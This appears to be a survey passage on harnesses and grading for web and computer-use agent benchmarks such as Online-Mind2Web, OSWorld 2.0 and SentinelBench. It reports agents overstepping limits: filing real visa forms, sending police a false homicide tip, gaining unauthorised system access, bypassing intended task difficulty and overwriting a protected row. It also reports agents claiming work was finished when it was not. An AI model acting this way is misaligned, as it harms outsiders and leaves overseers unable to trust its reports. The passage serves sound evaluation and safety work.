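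Separate copies take far fewer resources when the state is stored in the browser. WebStep opens a new browser for each task and loads that task's data. REAL's replicas work in a similar way, as long as the harness opens a fresh browser or clears the old one. But users in separate browsers can't affect each other, so an email sent from one copy of GoMail, the Gmail replica, can't arrive in another.

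Old results can also end up in new tests. According to its listed settings, AGI Inc's harness reuses stored results unless the tester asks for a fresh run. Someone repeating a test to see how much the scores vary could get the first result back and conclude that the agent is perfectly consistent.

### Putting the faults back

An agent could do well on a copy of a website and still struggle on the original, because copies lack the advertisements, login pages, slow connections and redesigns of real websites. WebArena and REAL log the agent in beforehand, and REAL leaves out CAPTCHAs. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their sites also lack personalised recommendations, parts that load late, and content that updates by itself.

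Testers can add many of these things back and know exactly what they added. REAL has settings that slow a site down or make a ride booking fail. Kara and colleagues wrote a program that works with any website because it intercepts the traffic between the browser and the server. It can delay a response, replace it with an error page or insert a pop-up, and it can do so on, for instance, every third visit to a certain page.

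The table shows their results for GPT-4o on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager, which uses live websites. In the "advice" columns, the agent had instructions to refresh the page after an error.

| Test | No added faults | Network errors | Network errors, with advice | Server errors | Server errors, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
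| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The agent often gave up when it saw an error. On WebArena, network errors cut its average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2. The advice helped in most cases, but not with network errors on REAL, where the success rate fell from 4.5% to 3.6%, a difference of one task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well refresh the page without being told.

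On WebArena and REAL, agents' scores fell noticeably when parts of the page arrived more than five seconds late, while on WebVoyager the delay had to exceed 30 seconds. The WebVoyager agent controls its browser with different software, which might explain why it tolerated longer delays, but the websites are different too.

Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin, like a dishonest advertisement. GPT-4o clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks.

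These experiments partly answer the objection by showing that testers can add faults to a copy and measure the effect. But the testers choose which faults to add and how often, so the resulting scores don't estimate how the agent would do on the real web. Redesigns are also largely untested, though WebStep's pages are separate from the underlying model, so a tester could in principle change the layout and keep the same tasks and graders.

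The results also can't show how well an agent's score on a copy predicts its score on the original site. That would require testing the same agent on the same tasks on both, and WebVoyager's tasks are different from those in WebArena and REAL.

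## Testing agents on live websites

Testing an agent on live websites is the most direct way to find out how it handles them, because it meets the same layouts, pop-ups and slow pages as any other visitor. It also avoids the work of building a copy. But unlike with a copy, the tester can't reset the site, freeze its content or read its database. An order or a message stays on the site after the run, the right answer to a task can change overnight, and the grader can often use only what the agent saw and did.

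Only some of OSWorld's tasks use the live web, but website redesigns and blocked network addresses still broke some of them. In a benchmark that runs entirely on live websites, any task can break this way.

### How Online-Mind2Web chooses its tasks

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. It builds on Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark that uses saved copies of pages. On saved pages, an agent can only follow the path an annotator recorded, because the copy doesn't include the rest of the site. When Xue and colleagues checked a random sample of 650 Mind2Web tasks against the live sites, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

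They removed ambiguous tasks, tasks the sites no longer supported, and sites with strong protection against bots. Removing protected sites is practical, but even this live test therefore omits one of the most common obstacles agents face on the web. The final set has 167 original tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from another live benchmark and 75 new ones. They rated difficulty by the number of steps a person needed, which made 83 tasks easy (up to five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard.

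When a task stops working, the team promises to replace it with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from different years may be based on different tasks.

The researchers also wanted tasks that require using the website. WebVoyager, the most widely used live test at the time, covers only 15 sites. They tested its tasks with a simple agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. The agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22% of a similar sample and only about 3% of the hard tasks. In the main experiment, each agent therefore started on the named website and was told not to use Google.

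### Grading without a stored answer

AssistantBench, another live test, asks only questions whose answers should stay the same, though some of its tasks have broken anyway. This restriction rules out tasks like finding the cheapest flight next week, and tasks that don't end in an answer. Online-Mind2Web includes such tasks, so its graders look at how the agent got its result.

For the original study, at least two people graded each run from the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. This is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built a model judge called WebJudge, which works in three stages:

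1. A model lists the task's explicit requirements, such as the location and rating of a restaurant.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The judge keeps those that score at least 3.
3. A model reads the task, the requirements, the list of actions and the selected screenshots, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

Selecting screenshots in stage 2 is useful because some runs have more than 100, which can be too many for the judge's context window. A judge that sees only the last screenshot can miss an important step.

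WebJudge has strict rules about filters. If the task is to find products between $25 and $200, an agent that sets the filter to $0 to $200 fails. But an agent that sets the right filters and finds no matches can pass, so the task is still usable when a shop sells out.

The judge also ignores the agent's final message, because agents sometimes claim to have met requirements that they haven't. WebVoyager's judge reads these messages, and it passed many failed runs as a result. However, a judge that ignores them could probably pass an agent that finds the right page but reports the wrong price.

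The table shows each agent's task completion rate as judged by people and by WebJudge (running on OpenAI's o4-mini), and how often the two judgments matched.

| Agent | People | WebJudge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
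| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |

The average agreement of 85.7% means that WebJudge and people disagreed on about 43 of each agent's 300 runs on average. The success rates they gave each agent differed by only 3.8 points on average, because WebJudge's wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancelled out. They cancelled out less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its figures imply that WebJudge failed about 40 runs that people had passed, and passed about 13 that people had failed.

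The choice of judge can change a score considerably. With GPT-4o as the judge, Operator scored 71.8%, more than ten points above its score from human graders. Xue and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version three times and found that the agents' scores varied little, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. Repeating the grading therefore wouldn't reveal that a judge's scores are too high, so someone has to compare its judgments with people's.

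### From 61% in 2025 to 97% in 2026

The scores in the table date from early 2025, when some developers reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, most agents scored about 30%, and SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did slightly better than three newer ones. Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to WebVoyager's easy tasks, its small range of websites and its unreliable grading.

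The ranking of the agents is less certain than the gap, because the agents had different limits. SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use could take up to 25 steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 50. Operator ran in OpenAI's own remote browser and spent up to 44 minutes on a difficult task.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later reported 22 more evaluations on the same benchmark. SeeAct running GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% for $246 with SeeAct and 40.0% for $1,577 with Browser Use, so changing the agent harness added about three points and multiplied the cost by about six.

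These scores are now out of date. In its own table, the company Browser Use lists its cloud agent at 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93% and the agent UI-TARS-2 at 88%. The cloud agent can also write Python code to extract data from a page, so its score doesn't measure only clicking and typing.

The same table gives 86% for an agent called ABP running Claude Opus 4.6, while Steel lists it at 90.53%. Different graders might explain the discrepancy, since scores can depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a custom judge did the grading, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page. More lenient grading is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 61% to 97%, but it could easily explain the gap between 93% and 97%, which is only 12 tasks.

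The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which runs the official leaderboard, lists human and automatic grades separately. For automatic grading, it asks everyone to use o4-mini as the judge and to leave the agent's own statements out of the record.

### Office files on a live service

If a task on a live website produces a file in the tester's own account, a program can grade the task by checking the file instead of screenshots. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) describes a test that does this with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint.

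The files are in a real folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. In an example task, a spreadsheet lists spending on paper, ink and tape, and the agent has to fill in the total for June. It takes a screenshot, clicks on cell C5, types 200, presses Enter and ends the run. A program then checks that C5 in the saved file shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. This catches unsaved work and unintended changes within the file without using a model.

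Unlike in OSWorld, the agent has no direct access to the files and doesn't receive the document's text or an accessibility tree. It also can't read the cells from the page's code, because Excel draws much of its interface as an image.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, including partial credit. Most of their lost points came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and Astra 99.9%, so the ranking at the top depends almost entirely on those two. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models.

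The agents mostly lost points by misreading the screen. For each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined in detail, misreading caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. Five of the seven lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Screenshot-based grading is also vulnerable to misreading, since a model judge could misread the same number the agent did.

The agents also rarely noticed or admitted their mistakes. In 400 attempts, the agent said it had finished but lost points, and in 349 of these (87%), it reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. A harness that relied on the agents' own reports would have counted all 349 as complete. Retrying often doesn't help, because some models get the same items wrong every time.

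Artificial Analysis also gave the models the same tasks and files with tools for running code instead of a browser. The top models scored two to three points higher with code, at a much lower cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while an attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a set of longer banking tasks, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra.

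Testers still don't control the service itself. Microsoft could move a button between two runs, which might change an agent's score even though the program that checks the file would still work. The published task times also don't include delays on the website. Terra's 1.9 minutes per task, for example, is estimated from the amount of text it generates and its usual generation speed, so it leaves out time spent waiting for Excel to load or save.

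### When a test affects real people

When an agent makes a mistake on a live website, it may submit a form that a real person has to deal with. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic described cases in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server, or reached data that required a payment or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

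In one case, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice environments failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). They filed one in May and 19 in August, and nobody had processed any of the applications when reviewers found them, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026).

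In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). A grader that only checked whether the agent had completed and sent the tip form would have passed this run.

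Anthropic has cut off internet access for its evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press (*Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026).

Outside testers have had similar problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

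A harness therefore has to prevent harm to outsiders, just as it has to reset the machine and grade the result. The amount of testing makes this more important. The 22 evaluations of Online-Mind2Web in 2025 came to about 6,600 runs on other people's websites, so even a rare mistake would probably have happened several times.

### Limiting what a test can reach

The most basic protection is a list of the addresses the test machine may contact. Most Online-Mind2Web tasks need a single website, so the list could contain that site and the services that supply its images, maps and login page. The list would also enforce the rule against using Google, which was only an instruction in the original study. Someone should first try the task by hand with the list in place, because a missing address could break the page and cause a failure unrelated to the agent's ability.

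The harness has to enforce the list from outside the machine the agent controls, and check that the enforcement works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Before each run, the harness could try to open a forbidden address and cancel the run if the address loads. It should also stop the run and record it as invalid if a practice website fails to load. That would probably have prevented the visa applications.

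Test accounts limit the damage further. The tester owns the account, keeps no real money or private data in it, and can delete whatever the agent creates. Artificial Analysis's OneDrive folder suits a test account because its files concern nobody else. But messages sent from a test account still reach real people, and hotel bookings still take up real rooms.

For tasks like these, the harness can let the agent click the final button and then block the resulting request before it leaves the test network. Kara and colleagues already intercept web traffic to add faults, and a similar program could save the blocked request for the grader. If the task is to book a room for two nights in March, the grader could check the hotel, the dates and the number of guests in the request. This would partly make up for the lack of a database to check.

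One drawback of blocking is that the agent never sees the confirmation page, so the run has to end there and can't test how the agent handles a rejected card or a second confirmation window. The program also has to distinguish a purchase from a search, since both send data to the website. The grader has to account for the block too, because WebJudge can fail a run that shows no submission or visible result. For police tips and visa applications, where one request that gets past the block could waste an investigator's time, testing on a copy of the website is safer.

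Finally, someone has to review the logs soon after each run. If a reviewer had noticed the visa application in May, Anthropic could have fixed the problem before the other 19 in August. Late reviews are also much harder. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that had internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. A harness that records each run's network access and every form it sends would make such a search much smaller.

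A harness can run some checks while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before any effect occurs, ends the task and alerts a person. But the monitor might not catch an agent sending a false tip to the police if the test allows access to the police website, so a harness for live sites also needs to check what the agent is about to submit.

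## OSWorld 2.0 and SentinelBench: tasks that change while the agent works

Two test harnesses from 2026 change the task during the run, following a script, so every agent has to deal with the same changes. By contrast, a copied website normally stays the same until the agent acts, and a live website changes in ways the tester can't control.

XLANG Lab announced OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, on 26 June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. The agent still has a full Ubuntu desktop, but much of the work now happens on 31 websites that the harness hosts. These include imitations of Gmail (MailHub) and Slack (TeamChat), and an online bank (VaultBank). The names differ from the originals partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't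 look for its messages in the real Gmail.

Before each run, the harness loads the task's starting records into the websites. As in REAL, several agents can share a site because each browser has its own records, which the site identifies by a cookie. After the run, the grader reads the final records and any files the agent uploaded. The agent can still visit the open web, so the tester doesn't control everything the agent might read.

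### A claim that changes halfway

In one task, the user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs reimbursed. In a run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent took 493 steps:

1. It read the employer's travel policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense.
2. It opened the receipts in MailHub. One lists the price of four nights, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, and the agent had to pick the total.
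3. It opened an old expense report to find the user's employee number, which appears nowhere else.
4. It compared the receipts with the charges in VaultBank.
5. It wrote a script that assembled three attachments from screenshots of the evidence.
6. It filled in five expense lines, uploaded the attachments and submitted the claim.

A new email can also arrive while the agent is working and change what the correct claim is. If the email announced a partial refund for a flight, an agent that had already entered the fare would have to notice the email, work out which entries were now wrong and correct them. The grader checks only the final claim, so the agent could lose points at step 493 for an amount that was right at step 290.

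The run scored 0.76 out of 1. The agent submitted the claim, but it got the location for a daily allowance slightly wrong and left some images out of the attachments.

In another task, the agent fills in a purchase order form according to rules that a manager posts on TeamChat and then changes several times. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for one camera. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor, so the agent has to reconsider items it has already accepted or rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the file behind the spreadsheet directly and overwrote a protected row.

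Ten of the 108 tasks change like this. The timing of the messages can affect how hard these tasks are. If a harness sends a correction ten minutes into every run, a fast agent may already have finished, while a slow one may not have read the original rules. Sending it after the agent takes a particular action, such as opening a certain request, would make the runs more alike, but only for agents that take that action.

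### A button that moves

Six other tasks change only what the screen shows. In one, the user wants to book a suite at a Paris hotel, and a pop-up advertisement keeps moving around the page. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks, but by then the pop-up has moved.

In this task, the user wants the same suite at the same hotel throughout, and the agent has understood the page correctly. The problem is response time, because the agent's information about the button's position is a few seconds old. With the purchase orders, an agent can click slowly as long as it keeps checking for messages and revises its earlier decisions.

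A harness should therefore record the two types of change separately. To explain a missed click, a tester needs to know where the button was when the click arrived, while explaining a wrong purchase order requires knowing when the correction appeared and whether the agent opened it.

In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. This suggests that they go too far in calling some of the moving-screen tasks structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. After repeated trouble with the pop-up, GPT-5.5 searched the website's code, found hidden addresses that the page uses for bookings, and called them directly, scoring 1.0.

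In a browser game that requires quick reactions, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. It completed three of the six moving-screen tasks, but it seems to have done at least two of them by avoiding the difficulty they were meant to test. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues reviewed the trajectories and labelled each difficulty as handled, blocked or untested. They labelled the game run "untested", even though it passed.

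### A user who knows only a few things

Some tasks can't be finished without asking a question. The agent asks through the `ASK_USER` command, and a language model answers using only the facts that the task's author gave it. If the model knew the whole task, the agent could ask it for the solution.

In a visa task, the agent has to show that a student has $18,000, but the bank certificate on the desktop shows only $12,000. In one run, the agent filled in all nine questionnaires, stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. It then noticed that the new file had the same account number and deposit date as the old one and was in a hidden folder with a random name, so it asked again. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking.

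Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user. When Yuan and colleagues tested it on prepared situations, human reviewers found all its answers reasonable. This simulated user is easier to build than the customer in τ²-bench or the callers in tests of spoken conversation, because it responds only when the agent asks it something.

### Twenty-seven checkpoints

The original OSWorld scores each task as pass or fail, so on a two-hour task, an agent that made one mistake at the end would get the same zero as an agent that did nothing. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into weighted checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. The reimbursement claim could have checkpoints for the right total, account code and attachments. The agent can meet them in any order, because the grader checks the final state.

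This produces two scores. The partial score is the average share of available points the agent earned. The completion rate is the percentage of tasks on which it passed every checkpoint.

Programs award most of the points, and model judges award the remaining 11.53% by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is appropriate for its purpose. No task gets more than half its score from the model judges. Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the main runs, agreed with people 98.5% of the time on checkpoints from 20 tasks.

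Judges can affect the completion rate more than their 11.53% share suggests, because one wrong "no" marks a finished task as incomplete. If a judge is 98.5% accurate and its mistakes are independent, it would make at least one mistake on about 6% of tasks with four judged checkpoints.

Each task went through three rounds of checks before release:

- A coding agent wrote unit tests, which are small programs that try out the grader on expected solutions.
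- Two people who hadn't written the task completed it from start to finish.
- Several leading AI agents attempted it, which sometimes revealed solutions the author hadn't thought of.

The team also looked for cases where the grader gave undeserved credit or withheld deserved credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, a driving route would pass. In the other direction, an agent could lose a point over a harmless difference in formatting. Depending on the task, the team made the check more flexible, clarified the instruction or removed the task.

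Some grading errors remain. Opus 4.7 handled the missing money in the visa task correctly but lost points because of a fault in how the grader standardises answers. In a later analysis of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, Yuan and colleagues flagged 46 in which a mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or grader recorded may have contributed to the failure. These runs include cases of expired logins and unexpected resets, so 46 isn't a count of grading errors, but it is large enough to matter when comparing agents.

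OSWorld 2.0 also makes some progress on detecting side effects, which Xie and colleagues had found no efficient way to do in the original. It has eight types of check for damage such as a corrupted document or a full disk, but uses them only on some tasks. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 uploaded a software project containing a secret key that the testers had planted, even though it had seen the key twice. The run still got a full score of 1.0 because safety results are reported separately.

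### Steps, pauses and batches

Several run settings can change a score even when the model stays the same. The table shows partial scores from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) under three step limits.

| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
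| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks more than twice as good as Opus 4.7 with 150 steps, but the two are practically equal with 500. Agents also differ in how much they can do in one step. An agent that can send several actions at once might click on a field, type an amount and press Tab in one step, while another needs three.

With a limit of 500 steps and one action per step, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks and used about 190 steps per task. With the same limit and several actions per step, it completed 20.6% and used 103 steps per task, but took about 482 actions. A step limit therefore allows some agents more actions than others, so a harness should record the number of actions too. An agent that batches actions also doesn't look at the screen between them, which is a drawback when the task can change.

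The harness waits three seconds after each action so pages can load. Opus 4.7 takes about 318 actions per task, so these waits add up to about 16 minutes. They don't help with the pop-up that moves while the model is processing the screenshot.

### From 20.6% to 41.7%

At launch, the best agent, Opus 4.8 with batching, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. In an analysis of four models by task length, none completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take people more than about two and three-quarter hours.

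The Opus run cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for the whole test. Few teams are likely to repeat the test often at that price. Each task counts for almost one percentage point of the score.

Much higher scores appeared within weeks, but most are partial scores. On 3 September 2026, Yutori listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. Epoch AI charts the completion rate instead, so the two sites can show very different scores for the same agent.

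A partial score has already been mistaken for a completion rate. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported a 73% "success rate" for Simular's agent, Sai, and concluded that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could be done without human intervention. According to Steel.dev, 73.0% is Sai's partial score, and the agent completed 28.25% of the tasks. Fable 5.1's partial score was only about five points higher, but it completed 41.7% of the tasks, nearly one and a half times as many as Sai.

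The later results aren't fully comparable with the launch results or with each other. Yuan and colleagues define each official release by exact versions of the tasks, websites and code, and advise comparing scores only within a release. Steel.dev notes that Fable 5.1's result comes from modified tasks and grading, and GPT-6 Astra's from a subset of tasks that work offline. When Yutori made its list, the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June, so the newer scores came from elsewhere.

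The same model can have different reported scores. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% in its comparison with Astra, while Yutori lists it at 62.7%. In the same comparison, OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75.

The exact order of the top agents is therefore uncertain. The overall improvement is probably real, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Yutori all report partial scores above 65%, more than ten points above the best launch result. The improvement in completion rate is harder to judge because the highest figure comes from a run with changed tasks and grading.

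The agent harness can also make a large difference. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of what is finished, an executor does one part of the task at a time, and an auditor inspects the computer but isn't allowed to change anything. With this arrangement, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 8.3% of the tasks, up from 2.8% in the official run. Opus 4.7 went from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of 34 tasks. Qwen's new setup also let it choose between the screen and the command line, so the division of roles may not explain all of its gain.

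### SentinelBench: watching for an event

In OSWorld 2.0, the agent always has something else to do when a message arrives. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on tasks where they mainly have to wait. In one task, the agent watches a stock and tells the user when it reaches $500. In another, it watches a page of job listings and applies if a new role mentions Kubernetes.

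SentinelBench has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites. Each task has a list of scheduled events, such as a new email or a rise in a share price. When an event is due, the server changes the website's database and the page shows the result. The event the agent is waiting for happens at a random time within ten minutes. Testers can stretch the schedule, for instance to 40 minutes.

SentinelBench accepts any web agent that a tester can start from a command line. The tester supplies one command with placeholders for the task and the starting URL, which the harness fills in before running the command. The agent can read the page as text or look at screenshots, and it can use any browser software. Its program only has to exit when it finishes.

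An agent might need 20 seconds to open its browser, which shouldn't count against it, so the harness first gives it a temporary address. When the agent opens this address, the server redirects it to the real page and starts the clock. The agent reports that it has finished by opening a contact form, which stops the clock and cancels the remaining events. The server then checks the result and resets the database.

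Because the harness accepts any agent, it records little of what happens inside one. It saves the agent's terminal output and result, but relies on the agent to report how many tokens (the units of text that determine the price) it used. Testers may need to add better logging to find out why an agent missed an event.

### Early, late and missed reactions

SentinelBench scores a reaction according to when the agent opens the contact form:

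- If the agent reports before the event, it fails.
- If it reports afterwards, it passes, and the harness records the delay as its reaction time. Some tasks also require an action, such as applying for the job, and the database must show that the agent did it.
- If it hasn't reported within 30 seconds of the end of the schedule, it fails.

Under the last rule, a slow reaction can count as a missed one. If the event comes at 9 minutes 50 seconds, the agent has only 40 seconds to respond. This should affect only a few tasks.

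If the event happened in every task, an agent could pass most of the tasks that require no other action by waiting nine and a half minutes and then always reporting it. The event therefore never happens in 20 of the 100 tasks, and the agent passes these only if it never reports the event. However, an agent that does nothing passes all 20. GPT-4o passed 48 tasks in one setup, and 19 of them were of this kind, so results by category are more informative than the total.

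The table compares two ways of waiting, both with GPT-5.4. With `sleep`, the agent pauses for a number of seconds it chooses, then looks at the page again. With `wait_for`, the agent describes what it is waiting for, and a small program checks the page's text every second and calls the model for a decision only when something new appears.

| Method | Longest task | Success | Median cost | Median reaction time |
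|---|---|---|---|---|
| `wait_for` | 10 minutes | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 seconds |
| `sleep` | 10 minutes | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 seconds |
| `wait_for` | 40 minutes | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 seconds |
| `sleep` | 40 minutes | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 seconds |

With `sleep`, the agents often paused for only five or ten seconds, or not at all, which added the cost of repeated model calls to check an unchanged page. Most of GPT-5.4's failures with `sleep` on the longer tasks came from giving up too early. In one shorter run, it ended the task by reporting that it hadn't found the message it was supposed to wait for.

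The faster reactions with `sleep` are partly misleading, because the harness calculates reaction time only for tasks the agent passed. An agent that gives up on the difficult waits can still have a low median reaction time. The times also depend on how quickly the model's server responds, so they are more useful for comparing two methods with the same model than for comparing models.

Waiting also makes the test slow to run. Running the 100 tasks one after another can take up to 17.5 hours, or about 67 hours in the longer version. Skipping ahead to the next event would save time, but every part of the system would have to skip ahead together, because web browsers use the clock to check security certificates, run animations and display labels like "posted 5 minutes ago".

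Most events in SentinelBench leave something the agent can still find later. An email stays in the inbox, so an agent that looks 40 seconds late can still pass. If a share price dipped below $500 for ten seconds and then recovered, the same agent would miss its chance to buy. Maldaner and colleagues leave tasks with such short-lived events to future versions of the benchmark.

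## ChronotopeGym: measuring whether an action arrives in time

ChronotopeGym is a test bed that measures whether a computer-use agent's action is still right when it arrives. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) built five small tasks in which the screen changes while the model is still choosing its next action. The harness records when each change happens and when each click arrives.

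### What the usual loop hides

Most computer-use agents take a screenshot only after each action, so they miss anything that happens on screen while the model is thinking or during the fixed pause after the action.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action on OSWorld. The pause after the action ranges from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts, and an agent can miss a message that appears and vanishes during a long pause.

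Removing the delay doesn't necessarily help. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a system that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, compared with the typical 2 to 3 seconds. With this system, GPT-6 Astra's time per OSWorld task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one run, the model opened the Save As window, received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared, and didn't get a useful one until 5.8 seconds later. The delay in the slower system had unintentionally given applications time to respond.

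In 2025, agents were much slower. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a typical user less than 30 seconds. Agent S2 spent between 75% and 94% of its time planning and reviewing its own actions. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each request to the model included the whole history. The paper also provides an efficient human solution for each of the 369 tasks. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

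By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting had scored 90.8% on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks, at about 90 seconds per task. Part of that speed comes from batching actions. The model averaged 5.9 batches per task, or roughly 15 seconds per batch.

### Four events and four failures

Developers usually measure an agent's speed as the time from screenshot to action. Chen and Wang split this period up by recording four events:

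- E (environment change): something that matters for the task changes.
- O (observation available): a screenshot reaches the agent.
- D (decision fixed): the agent can no longer change its action.
- A (action received): the click or key press reaches the application.

Suppose the agent has to click a moving balloon and always needs the same time to decide. It can still fail in four ways:

- Missed: the relevant evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
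- Stale: a newer screenshot arrives before the decision is final, but the agent aims using an older one.
- Invalidated: the click is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when the application receives it.
- Late: the click arrives after the deadline.

Chen and Wang use two runs of the same task to show why the delay alone can't separate these cases. The agent must click a notification before it disappears. In both runs, the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the screenshot and failed.

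In the first run, the notification was still on the screen when the agent committed to its click, but it disappeared before the click arrived. This invalidated the click, and faster delivery could have prevented that. In the second run, the notification disappeared before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent missed the change. Faster delivery alone would not have helped, because the agent needed a more recent screenshot.

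The categories overlap a little. The click in the first run arrived after the opportunity had closed, so by Chen and Wang's definition it was also late. A harness should therefore save the four times as well as the name of the failure.

It also has to get the time of the environment change from the application, because the agent may never see that change. This is easy on a page the tester built, but on a live website the tester could at best estimate the time from a screen recording.

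### Five tasks and three clocks

Each ChronotopeGym task changes a different thing while the agent is responding.

| Task | What changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | A temporary button disappears | The click lands on the button while it is there |
| Moving Balloon | The balloon drifts or jumps | The click lands on the balloon's current position |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | A new four-digit code replaces the old one | The typed code matches the one then on the screen |
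| Displaced Button | A banner appears and pushes the Continue button down | The click lands on the button's new position |
| Reversing Trading Signal | A signal to buy becomes a signal to sell | The order matches the current signal |

The remedy also differs by task. With the notification, the agent only has to act faster. With the balloon, the code and the displaced button, it can keep its plan but needs new coordinates or a new value. When the trading signal reverses, the planned action itself is wrong.

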